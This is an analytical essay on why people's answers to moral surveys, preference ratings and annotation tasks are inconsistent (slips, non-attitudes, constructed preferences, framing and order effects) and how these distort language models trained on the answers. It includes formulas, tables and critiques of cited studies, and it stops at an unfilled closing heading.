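Few people choose a plainly worse option. Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, obtained results from 14 studies that tested for this. The share choosing the worse option ranged from 0% to 21%, but it exceeded 10% in only one study, where neither option was actually better in every respect. A model that includes random errors predicts that even attentive people will sometimes choose the worse option. In half of the tests analysed, fewer people did so than the model predicted.

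### Why the figures differ

The table puts the results for repeated questions on the same footing, as the share of answers that matched.

| Questions | Time between answers | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients, contested cases | Same session to two weeks | About 80% |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 6–8 days | About 75% |
| Health states, Germany | 4–6 weeks | 80.2% |
| Health states, France | 4–6 weeks | 70.6% |
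| Medication, Australia | Same session | 77% |
| Depression care, Kenya | Same session | 57.9% |

The kidney figure is the estimate from the published averages. For the sacrificial dilemmas, two ratings match if they fall on the same side of the midpoint or both fall on it.

The difficulty of a case has the clearest influence on how often people contradict themselves. Boerstler and colleagues could have reported reliability of 99%, 93% or 86% from the same 52 people, depending on whether they counted the easy cases, all six cases or only the most contested one. The overall reliability of a survey that draws its pairs at random therefore depends on its mix of easy and hard cases.

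Chance agreement complicates the comparison further. Many researchers correct for it with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If people choose each of two options half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so 76.4% agreement gives a kappa of (0.764 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.528. Correcting for chance lowers the figure much more when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In *Consumer Participation in Quality Improvements for Chronic Disease Care*, cancer patients ticked the improvements they wanted at their clinic and later repeated the exercise. For four of the improvements, about 95% to 97% of the answers matched, but kappa was below 0.4. If 96% of patients leave a box unticked each time, for example, chance agreement is 92.3%, and an observed agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.35. Kappa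 can therefore be low even when patients rarely change their answers.

Correlations have a similar weakness. Of the six sacrificial dilemmas, the one about killing a healthy patient for his organs had the fewest reversals, at 8%, but its correlation of 0.61 was below average. This is probably because most people gave it similar ratings, so there were few differences between them that could reappear in the second round.

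The length of the delay doesn't explain the differences in the table, although a longer delay should produce more changes. The lowest figure comes from a question repeated within one session, and the German and French surveys differ by almost ten percentage points despite having the same delay. Practice may make people change their answers less often. In the study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, the share of reversals fell from 14% between the first two rounds to 12% between the second and third, and the correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.74.

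Exclusions probably make people look more consistent than they are. Boerstler and colleagues left out more than a third of their recruits for giving too few answers and discarded any session with a failed attention check. Luyten and Kessels removed 35% of their responses, including those from people who chose a plainly worse vaccine, rushed through the survey or always gave the same answer. According to *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, there is no standard for how many failed tests should disqualify a respondent.

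The usual tests are also poor at identifying whom to exclude. In *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, Jonker, Roudijk and Maas tried them in four new surveys and found them unreliable. A statistic based on how well a model predicted all of a person's choices did considerably better in nearly every comparison. Excluding people who fail can also bias the sample, because they may have more trouble with numbers or medical information, as Tervonen and colleagues point out. A survey meant to represent the public should include their views too, even if their answers are harder to interpret.

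## Is an inconsistent answer noise, a change of mind or no opinion at all?

Whether researchers should exclude people who contradict themselves depends on why their answers changed. Suppose a survey asks a woman which of two patients should get a kidney, and she picks patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday. She may have preferred A all along and picked B by mistake, which is called a swapping error. She may have had no preference until she read the question, and formed one each time from whatever came to mind, perhaps the patients' ages on Monday and their children on Thursday. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. She may have had no opinion on either day and answered anyway, in which case her answers were non-attitudes. Or she may have thought about the case on Wednesday and changed her mind.

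Two inconsistent answers look the same in the data whether the respondent made a random slip, changed their mind or had no opinion. Collecting more answers will average out random slips, but it can't produce an opinion that nobody holds. If the respondent changed their mind, the older answer is out of date.

### Guessing, slipping and constructing

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964), an essay on American voters' political opinions. Interviewers had asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and on many issues a person's earlier answer barely predicted the later one. Converse doubted that so many people had changed their minds. Switches in one direction almost exactly balanced switches in the other. Answers four years apart were also typically as closely related as answers two years apart, whereas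 real changes of mind should accumulate and weaken the relation over time. A model in which people either held a fixed view or guessed afresh each time could fit the data. Half of the guessers would repeat their previous answer by chance, so there would be twice as many guessers as people who changed sides.

Random slips can produce the same figures, however. Suppose that 80% of people give the same answer twice. Perhaps 60% have firm views and 40% guess, or perhaps everyone has a preference but picks the other answer by mistake 11% of the time, in which case about 20% of people would change their answer (2 × 0.11 × 0.89). Asking a third time doesn't distinguish these explanations, because about 70% of people would give three identical answers under either. The difference becomes clear only after many rounds. After ten, about 60% of people will have given the same answer every time if the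 rest are guessing, but only about 30% if everyone slips occasionally.

The kidney study with ten sessions came close to such a test. On its contested cases, some people always gave the same answer and others split their answers evenly, which looks more like guessing than occasional error. But an even split doesn't prove that someone has no opinion, because a person who believes two patients are equally deserving will do the same.

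Guesses and slips don't explain why people's answers shift in a particular direction when the question changes. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which this happened. In one, visitors to a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when the researchers asked for the lowest price at which people would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Random slips would produce reversals in both directions, but the published figures imply that only around a tenth of those who chose the riskier bet priced the safer one higher. People setting a price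 apparently anchor on the amount they could win, while people making a choice pay more attention to the odds.

Economists ran their own experiments hoping to discredit this result, but kept finding it. It disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, and a moral survey has none of these.

Slovic also describes a choice between two road safety programmes, in which 67% of people picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the more expensive programme. People seem to give the most important attribute extra weight when they choose. Pairwise comparisons may therefore exaggerate how much respondents care about the attribute they consider most important, even if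 their answers are perfectly consistent.

The four explanations predict different results when a researcher repeats a question, rewords it or gives people time to reflect.

| Explanation | Same question again | Different wording | Time to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Occasional departures from a usual answer, mostly in close cases | No consistent shift | Fewer departures |
| Constructed preference | Stable while the same considerations come to mind | A shift in a predictable direction | Answers may settle as people find reasons |
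| Non-attitude | No better than guessing | More guessing, or answers that follow any available cue | Little improvement, unless people form an opinion |
| Considered change | The new answer lasts | The new answer holds under either wording | Changes that people can explain |

In the trolley study that repeated its questions over several weeks, people who had reversed a verdict once were much more likely than others to reverse it again. This is evidence against considered changes of mind as the usual explanation for inconsistent answers. The large wording effect in the disease problem is more consistent with people forming preferences as they answer than with random error. In most surveys, several of these explanations probably apply at once.

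### From 10 to 100 for the same greeting

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these distinctions to the ratings that developers use to train language models. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*), they criticize developers for working hard on combining people's ratings without first checking that the ratings express preferences.

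The researchers examined two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored language models' replies from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored each of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (most harmful).

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored similar material at least 15 points apart. In 70 of these pairs, the model's replies were not identical, so different scores could be reasonable. After further checks, 44 pairs remained in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. The researchers sorted the 44 pairs into four categories.

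| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as misreading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

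The examples are striking, but the percentages are weak evidence. The researchers assigned the categories by judgement, relying heavily on whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the material. They couldn't for greetings and thanks, so they classed all 18 of those exchanges as non-attitudes. They then cite the close link between content type and category as support for the scheme, although they had used the content to choose the category. A rating may also depend on what a person has just read, so a plain greeting could look excellent after several bad replies. The scheme has no category for a considered change of mind, so the researchers could not have identified one.

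The 44 cases are weak evidence about moral judgement because only four concerned contested values. Because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed, the 57% they called non-attitudes is a share of the contradictions they found, not of all ratings.

### The same request in different words

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests with similar text. Their software found seven sufficiently similar pairs, which gave 673 comparisons of two scores by the same person. One researcher judged that three of the pairs were the same request in different words. For these three pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. The researchers attribute the large gaps to constructed preferences that depend on surface wording.

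Two of the three pairs produced nearly all of these gaps. In one, the first request was for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. The second was for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdowns. One person gave the first 100 and the second 0. The average also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7, and a shift in one direction is what we would expect if wording shapes the answer. But the two requests may not be equivalent, because the first sounds like sabotage, while the second could come from a reckless operator who wants more electricity.

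The other pair was about how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. 22.2% of people gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. Random error would produce differences that cancel out like this. They could also arise if people noticed different details, since one version included the phrase "without exploiting them" and the other included a request for "detailed steps".

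The data can't settle this, because no request was repeated in the same wording. Some people would have given scores more than 30 points apart even if the wording had stayed the same, and nobody knows how many. A follow-up survey by the same team had only 15 participants.

In the remaining four pairs, the researcher judged one request to be worse than the other. People scored the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of comparisons, which the team interprets as a sign of non-attitudes. This interpretation is convincing for the person who gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. It is less convincing for the pair with the highest rate of supposed mistakes (11.2%), two questions about household objects that people use to injure themselves. The researcher expected the words "I want to understand the risks to avoid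 them" to make the first question less harmful, but a wary rater might see them as a pretext.

### Who is left after filtering?

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen if developers removed inconsistent raters. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, the researchers calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of their scores chosen at random}}$$

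The paper treats a low ratio as evidence of stable preferences. People with below-median ratios rated requests an average of 13.2 points more harmful than people with above-median ratios did. The paper reports that in simulations with five raters per request, removing the inconsistent half changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

That percentage is doubtful. According to the paper's appendix, keeping only the consistent raters flipped the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and keeping only the inconsistent raters flipped it for 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two. The researchers also report no comparison with removing half the raters at random, which would flip some verdicts too if opinion was evenly divided.

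The ratio is a bigger problem, because it never compares two answers to the same question. Li and colleagues chose requests that ranged from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should give very different scores within a theme. Two people might rate five requests about self-harm, each more serious than the last. One gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while the other gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm. If both use the whole scale for other themes, the first person's ratio will be near 1 and the second's will be 0. The filter would remove the first person, who distinguished between the requests, and keep the second. Blanket disapproval of certain topics could also help explain why the "consistent" raters saw more harm.

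Removing half the raters in this way would raise the average harm score by about 6.6 points. The filter might not exclude any particular demographic group, since education, politics and other traits hardly predicted the ratio. But it would exclude many people who hold the legitimate view that a chatbot may answer borderline questions. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower harm scores, and that models predicted ratings better when adapted to individual raters. The second finding suggests that most disagreement didn't come from guessing, though it doesn't show that the permissive raters were the predictable ones.

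Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model to test whether filtering would improve it, and they leave that question open. Their scheme also assumes that researchers can separate constructed preferences from genuine ones. Slovic thinks people generally construct their preferences when choices are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. If he is right, a strict filter would leave very little. He cites a proposal that survey designers should work like architects and help people build a defensible view, since there may be no finished view to uncover.

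### Do framing effects discredit moral intuitions?

Philosophers also disagree about whether people should trust their own moral verdicts. In 2008, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects undermine moral intuitions, by which he meant moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from other beliefs. Diverting a trolley can't be right when described as saving five people and wrong when described as killing one, so anyone whose verdict changes with the description must be wrong in one of the two cases. Since such effects occur in many circumstances, and informed people ought to know this, he concluded that nobody is justified in relying on an intuition in those circumstances without independent support.

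In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable only if they are likely to determine people's answers. The paper estimates that likelihood from the difference in answers between groups who saw different versions. In a 1996 experiment about a man who lied about a car's defect to sell it, 88% of participants thought it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger when the stranger came first, compared with 66% when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton infers a 22% chance that order determined a participant's answer. The average across the 30 statistically significant effects in the review was about 20%, so roughly 80% of answers would have stayed the same under the other version. That average is well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested was too high.

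As with the disease problem, a gap between groups gives only the minimum share of people who would switch. In the car experiment, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 46%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that only a study that shows the same people both versions can measure this properly. They ran one on four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that even if people's verdicts are fairly stable, framing still affects how strongly they hold them. A survey that collects ratings would record those changes too.

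Demaree-Cotton also considers how several framing effects might act together, but finds no research on it. If three independent effects each had a 20% chance of changing an answer, only 51% of answers would remain unchanged. This is a realistic concern for surveys, because every question has a position in the sequence, a wording and a viewpoint.

A survey's overall result can reverse even if 80% of people keep their answers. If the other 20% all switch from the majority view to the minority view, a 60–40 split becomes 40–60. Each person might be justified in trusting their own answer even though researchers couldn't tell what most people think.

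Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that the average could mean either that framing decides a fifth of everyone's answers or that it decides all the answers of a fifth of the people. Removing unreliable respondents can solve the problem only if they form a distinct group.

### When an earlier question teaches something

Sinnott-Armstrong treats the order of the cases as morally irrelevant. Order can't make an action right or wrong, but an earlier case can alert someone to a reason they had overlooked. A respondent in a kidney survey might first choose the younger of two patients without considering that the older one has children. A later case, involving a patient with three children, might make them realise that dependants matter more to them than age. If the first pair came up again, they might choose the older patient, and with good reason. A researcher who removed them for inconsistency would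 lose a respondent who had thought about the questions.

Demaree-Cotton similarly argues that people who answer differently when the viewpoint changes may be responding to a morally relevant difference. In one experiment, people read about a traveller who could save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 53% thought the traveller had a duty to shoot when he was called Jim, but only 19% did when the traveller was "you". This may be because people know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

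If people learn from earlier cases, those who have seen the same cases should end up with similar views, whatever the order. The evidence is mixed. The order of the trolley cases affected which principles philosophers endorsed in 2012, but not in 2015. In the shipwreck experiments, telling jurors about drawing lots had little effect, so new information alone doesn't seem to explain the order effect there.

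A more direct test would show people the same cases in different orders, then let everyone revise all their answers at the end. If the groups' final answers agreed, that would suggest people had learned from the cases, and the final answers would be the better ones to use for training. If the groups still differed, the order itself would be the likely cause, since everyone would have seen the same cases.

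## What do these effects do to a model trained on the answers?

Researchers train preference models on answers that mix people's preferences with slips, guesses and the influence of the questionnaire. Random slips make preferences look weaker than they are, and can reverse a result if one side slips more often than the other. A shift caused by order or wording also ends up in the model, and surveying more people does not remove it.

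### Random slips weaken every preference

Suppose that a share *p* of respondents prefer patient A to patient B, and that everyone picks the wrong patient with probability *t*, the rate of swapping errors. A then receives votes from people who prefer A and answer correctly, and from people who prefer B and slip:

$$\text{observed share} = p(1-t) + (1-p)t = t + (1-2t)\,p$$

The larger side always loses more votes to slips than it gains. If 80% prefer A and 10% of answers are slips, A loses 8 percentage points from its supporters and gains 2 from B's, which leaves 74%.

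Researchers can estimate *t* by asking the same question twice. A person's two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement} = (1-t)^2 + t^2 = 1 - 2t(1-t) \quad\text{and}\quad t = \frac{1-\sqrt{2\times\text{agreement}-1}}{2}$$

Because an AMCE is a difference between two shares, the *t* at the start of the formula for the observed share cancels out, and the AMCE is multiplied by 1 − 2*t*, which shrinks it. The table shows the effect at several levels of agreement.

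| Agreement on a repeated question | Slips (*t*) | A true 80% appears as | AMCEs shrink by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 78.5% | 5% |
| 85% | 8.2% | 75.1% | 16% |
| 75% | 14.6% | 71.2% | 29% |
| 65% | 22.6% | 66.4% | 45% |

If all respondents mistakenly choose the option they don't prefer equally often, every average marginal component effect (AMCE) shrinks by the same proportion and the ranking of the effects stays the same. If respondents give the same answer to a repeated question 75% of the time, the Moral Machine's AMCE of 0.49 for age would have been about 0.69 without these mistakes, and its AMCE of 0.06 for staying on course would have been about 0.08.

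The scores in a Bradley–Terry model shrink less evenly, because they depend on log-odds. When 80% of people prefer A, the true gap between the scores is 1.39, but with slips at 14.6% the model learns a gap of 0.91. When 99% prefer A, the true gap is 4.60 and the model learns 1.71. The second gap should be 3.3 times the first, but in the model it is less than twice as large. This would mislead anyone who used the scores to decide how much of one attribute should outweigh another. The distortion would not have affected the kidney exchange algorithm, which needed only the ranking of the profiles.

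Slips also limit how accurate a model can appear. At the same error rate, a model that correctly predicted everyone's true preference would match only 85% of their answers. The neural network that predicted 78.9% of Moral Machine choices may therefore have been closer to the best possible result than it seems.

### How often do people slip?

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, ran 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents in total. As part of this work, they repeated eight published conjoint studies from political science, on subjects such as housing, immigration and climate agreements. Respondents made five choices, then faced the first one again with the left and right options swapped. Their two answers matched 77% of the time on average, ranging from 73.0% to 80.7% across studies. None of the 9,472 respondents reported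 noticing a repeated question. Inattention is unlikely to be the main cause of the mismatches, because the researchers had already removed people who failed an attention check.

The averages were much more stable than the individual answers. The eight studies contained 170 average marginal component effects (AMCEs), and in a typical study the published and new values had a correlation of 0.9. This supports the ranking of the effects but is little evidence of their size, since slips would have shrunk the old and new estimates by similar amounts.

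To undo the weakening, Clayton and colleagues reverse the formulas:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed share} - t}{1-2t} \qquad\qquad \text{true AMCE} = \frac{\text{observed AMCE}}{1-2t}$$

When respondents give the same answer to a repeated question 77% of the time, correcting for the inconsistency raises every average marginal component effect (AMCE) by about 36%. For older surveys that repeated no questions, researchers can estimate agreement from pairs of tasks that differ in several attributes. They measure how agreement rises as the tasks become more alike, then extend the line to identical tasks. In all eight studies, this estimate came close to the figure from the repeated question.

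The correction assumes that each person's preference stays fixed during the survey, and that a slip on one occasion doesn't make a slip on the next more likely. Someone who misreads "years of life gained" the same way both times will agree with themselves and still be wrong. It also assumes that slips are unrelated to which option a person prefers. The simplest version uses a single *t* for the whole survey, whatever options people see.

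Clayton and colleagues defend the single *t* with an experiment on 48 pairings of news articles. Agreement differed significantly from the average for three pairings in one sample and five in another, when chance would produce two or three. But kidney surveys don't fit this pattern. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, people gave much more stable answers on easy cases than on contested ones. If 99% of people choose the same patient in an easy case and a researcher applies a *t* of 14.6%, the corrected share is an impossible 119%.

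The supplement to the 2026 paper reports a similar result for candidates with no party label. Agreement was 7 to 16 percentage points higher when each candidate's policies were all liberal or all conservative than when they were mixed. Clayton and colleagues regard this design as too artificial to matter for research on elections. But in a kidney survey, random profiles will regularly produce pairs in which nearly everything favours one patient.

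In the supplement, Clayton and colleagues also consider other reasons why answers might vary. One is random utility, the usual justification for the Bradley–Terry model, which holds that the value a person gives each option fluctuates from one choice to the next. If so, someone who chooses A 80% of the time isn't making mistakes the other 20%, and they say researchers should not apply the correction. They think this account rarely fits conjoint surveys, citing experiments in which people broke the rules of expected utility theory. But it predicts that people will waver mostly over close decisions, as they did in the kidney studies.

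Guessing causes a different problem. Suppose half of respondents have no opinion and guess, while the other half always give their real view. Agreement is again 75%. If 80% of the people with opinions prefer A, the survey shows 65%, and the correction raises this to only 71%. The right adjustment therefore depends on why people contradict themselves.

### When slips reverse the result

If people on one side slip more than people on the other, the majority can lose. Suppose that 55% of respondents prefer A but pick B by mistake 30% of the time, while 45% prefer B and slip only 5% of the time. A's share of the answers is

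$$0.55 \times 0.70 + 0.45 \times 0.05 = 0.4075$$

A model trained on these answers would favour B, even though the true share for A is 55%. The standard correction increases the error, because average agreement of about 73% implies a *t* of 16.4% and a corrected share for A of only 36%.

Fitting a separate model to each person doesn't necessarily help. With enough answers, the Bradley–Terry gap is 0.85 towards A for each A supporter and 2.94 towards B for each B supporter, because more consistent answers produce a larger gap, just as a stronger preference would. Averaging the gaps across everyone gives a model that chooses A only 30% of the time. A vote in which each person's model counted equally would restore A's 55% majority. Noothigattu and colleagues averaged their voters' weights, and the result nearly always agreed with a simulated vote, so such reversals were rare among their fitted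 models. However, those models were fitted to too few answers per voter to show who was prone to slips.

There is some evidence that error rates differ between groups. Clayton and colleagues found that younger, male and non-white respondents tended to contradict themselves more often, though this varied between studies. They therefore recommend estimating the error rate, *t*, separately for each group that researchers want to compare. If one group has a true AMCE of 0.45 and an error rate of 20%, its observed AMCE is 0.27. A second group with a true AMCE of 0.40 and an error rate of 10% has an observed AMCE of 0.32, so its preference looks stronger than the first group's even though it is weaker.

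When the researchers corrected thousands of comparisons between groups in their eight studies, about 82% of the differences grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed direction. In a survey on climate migration by Arias and Blair, for example, Republicans seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting house cleaners before the correction, but less opposed after it. These percentages depend on which groups the researchers chose to compare, and many of those groups differed very little before the correction. Separate estimates also can't solve the problem in the example of A and B unless the people who prefer A belong to a group that the researcher can identify.

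### A million answers with the same bias

Larger samples reduce chance variation, but they have no effect on a shift that applies to everyone. Suppose that 45% of the public would choose patient A under neutral wording, and that a survey's actual wording raises this by ten points. With a million independent answers, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1{,}000{,}000}} = 0.0005$$

or 0.05 percentage points. The survey will report 55%, with a margin of error of about 0.1 points either way, and the true figure is 45%. A neutral survey with just 25 answers would have a standard error of ten points, so its typical error would be about as large.

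Repeating the question would not reveal a framing effect, because the same wording would push people the same way again. Researchers can measure the effect only by giving some people a different version of the question. Correcting for random slips can magnify the effect. When 75% of repeated answers agree, the correction divides by 0.71, which turns a ten-point shift in the answers into a 14-point shift.

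### What does an average over orders represent?

Randomising the order corrects well for a habit of clicking on the left, but sequence effects are harder to average out because the average depends on which other questions are in the survey. Adding more cases like Push would lower the average rating of Switch, even if every respondent saw the cases in random order.

The average may not describe anyone's view in any setting. If the original disease problem had used each wording half the time and pooled the answers, 47% would have chosen the certain programme. The public would look almost evenly divided, even though the two wordings produced clear majorities in opposite directions.

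Averaging answers from different contexts can also produce a new ranking. Suppose respondents who have just read about a patient with children rank three patients A, B, C, with B only just behind A. Respondents who have just read about a patient with a long wait rank them C, B, A, with B only just behind C. In the combined data, B ranks above both A and C, although it came first in neither context. B might be a sensible compromise, but this result is not evidence that any group of people prefers B.

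This happened when Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse. They used six sets of scenarios that differed in severity, presented each set in two orders, and looked for a consistent ranking of moral principles. After they averaged the 12 sets of answers for each model, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were very similar. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The average combined answers across severity levels as well as orders, so order was not the only cause.

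Whether it is useful to average answers over question orders depends on how people will use the model. A committee that reviews many patients in varying sequences might reasonably want such an average. For a car in a single emergency, no previous dilemma influences the decision, so answers to the first question in a survey may be a closer match.

### Are inconsistent people harder to model?

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues followed people long enough to test this. In each of up to five sessions, participants made 60 choices between patients described by eight features. Six cases appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the analysis covers only them. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case.

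The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and checked how well these models agreed. They then split the participants into four groups at the median of each measure.

| Answers to repeated cases | Models from different sessions | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
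| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then simplified in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and changed the weight they gave them |

The groups are split at medians, so they show who was more or less stable than others in the study, and may not be distinct types of people. The simplification in the two groups with stable answers could mean that people were working out what mattered to them, or that they were tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone aren't enough to tell which.

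A Bradley–Terry model with a neural network was trained on 80% of each person's answers and tested on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. A version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was trained on everyone's answers together. The gap was only 5 points, but it made more errors than the first model in every group.

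The researchers tested the models on answers that also contained slips, so the 16-point gap doesn't show that the models learned the unstable people's judgement less well. If one person slips 5% of the time and another 20%, a perfect model of each will appear wrong 5% and 20% of the time. Comparing the predictions with each person's most frequent answer to the repeated cases would be a fairer test. Slips in the training answers probably also made the models worse, but the study can't separate the two effects.

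For people who were unstable on both measures, models trained on the first, third or fourth session also became less accurate as people answered more questions after training. Models trained on the second session showed a similar but weaker trend. Slips at a constant rate would not cause this, so these people's priorities may have drifted, or they may have become more careless. The decline was small. For models trained on the first session, each doubling of the number of questions since training added less than one percentage point to the error rate.

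The people who were easiest to model decided by one or two features, while those who weighed many considerations looked unreliable. A developer who dropped them because their answers were hard to predict would change whose morality the model learned. The filter that flipped some harm labels in PluriHarms had a similar effect.

### Screen layout and the labels on tweets

Annotation means labelling examples so that a model can learn from them. It raises many of the same problems as a moral survey, and researchers have studied how its design affects the trained model.

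Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of a task. All five covered the same 3,000 tweets, and annotators decided whether each tweet contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither.

| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
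| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All the hate speech questions, then all the offensive language questions | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All the offensive language questions, then all the hate speech questions | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators who finished one question for all their tweets before starting the other applied each label less often when its question came second, possibly because they were tired. The order effect was larger in an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe. Annotators in that experiment labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

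The researchers then trained separate models on the labels from each version, using BERT, an older language model. On a test set that combined all five versions, models trained on labels from the single-screen task were the least accurate at detecting offensive language, at 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. These figures average the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets. However, models were no more accurate on labels from their own version of the task than on labels from the other versions. They should have been if each had learned the quirks of its own questionnaire.

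For hate speech, the models' predictions also agreed with each other more than the annotators' majority labels did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the majority labels from different versions scored between 0.48 and 0.60, and the models' predictions scored between 0.75 and 0.84. Training seems to have averaged out a lot of random disagreement. Different people labelled each version, so some of that disagreement would have occurred even if the screens had been identical.

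Beck, Eckman and colleagues found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that people's labels also depend on the order in which they see the items. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that an annotator noticed a tendency to give texts lower scores after scoring several highly subjective ones. Such contrasts partly cancel out if each annotator sees a different random order, but a shared order pushes everyone's labels for a given text in the same direction.

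### When language models supply the labels

Developers increasingly replace human annotators with language models, but the models' labels can also depend on how the task is designed. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models in 12 versions of the task, and ran each version three times. The versions differed in whether the model judged the two labels together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. On a scale where 0 is chance, a model's median agreement with itself was 0.91 when the version stayed the same and 0.76 when it changed. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and version.

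Reiter and colleagues express this as a design effect, the total variance of an estimate divided by the variance from sampling alone. The design effects for language models were 77 for offensive language and 111 for hate speech, compared with 13 to 15 for the human annotators in the earlier study. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the figures for language models include variance from the choice of model as well as the design of the task. In a closer comparison, the spread between designs was 1.4 times as large for the models as for people on offensive language, and 1.9 times as large on hate speech.

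A design effect of 14 means that 3,000 tweets give an estimate about as precise as 214 would if the design made no difference. Labelling more tweets with the same design would not help, because it would shrink only the sampling part of the variance. Tests on people are also a poor guide to how the models behave. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the share that the models called offensive by 2.7 points.

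Other tests from 2026 show that order and wording also affect language models' moral choices. In Wasson and colleagues' study, reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking of moral principles, or where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so they might do better in normal use. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that option order had some effect on all three language models tested, in a task that compared business models.

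Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine a vote by all living people. Anyone who chose A would survive, while those who chose B would die unless at least half of all people chose B. When the question stated these rules directly, the models picked B in 4.3% of trials. When the wording was instead that everyone would survive if most people chose B, they picked B in 68.8%. The two versions describe the same rules, but the second leaves readers to work out that A is always safe. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have reacted less strongly.

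The size of a framing effect also depends on what it is compared with. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three small models changed their decision in 28.6% of cases, on average, after a rewording meant to preserve the facts. But paraphrases with no intended slant also changed about 18% of decisions. The clearest effect in moral dilemmas came from descriptions that emphasised values favouring the other option, which changed 33% to 43% of decisions, compared with 12% to 14% for paraphrases. Some of these rewordings change more than style. One turned "a post with harmful ideology" into a contested idea that opens a debate, which a careful human reader might also treat as a different case.

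### Scoring language models against the Moral Machine

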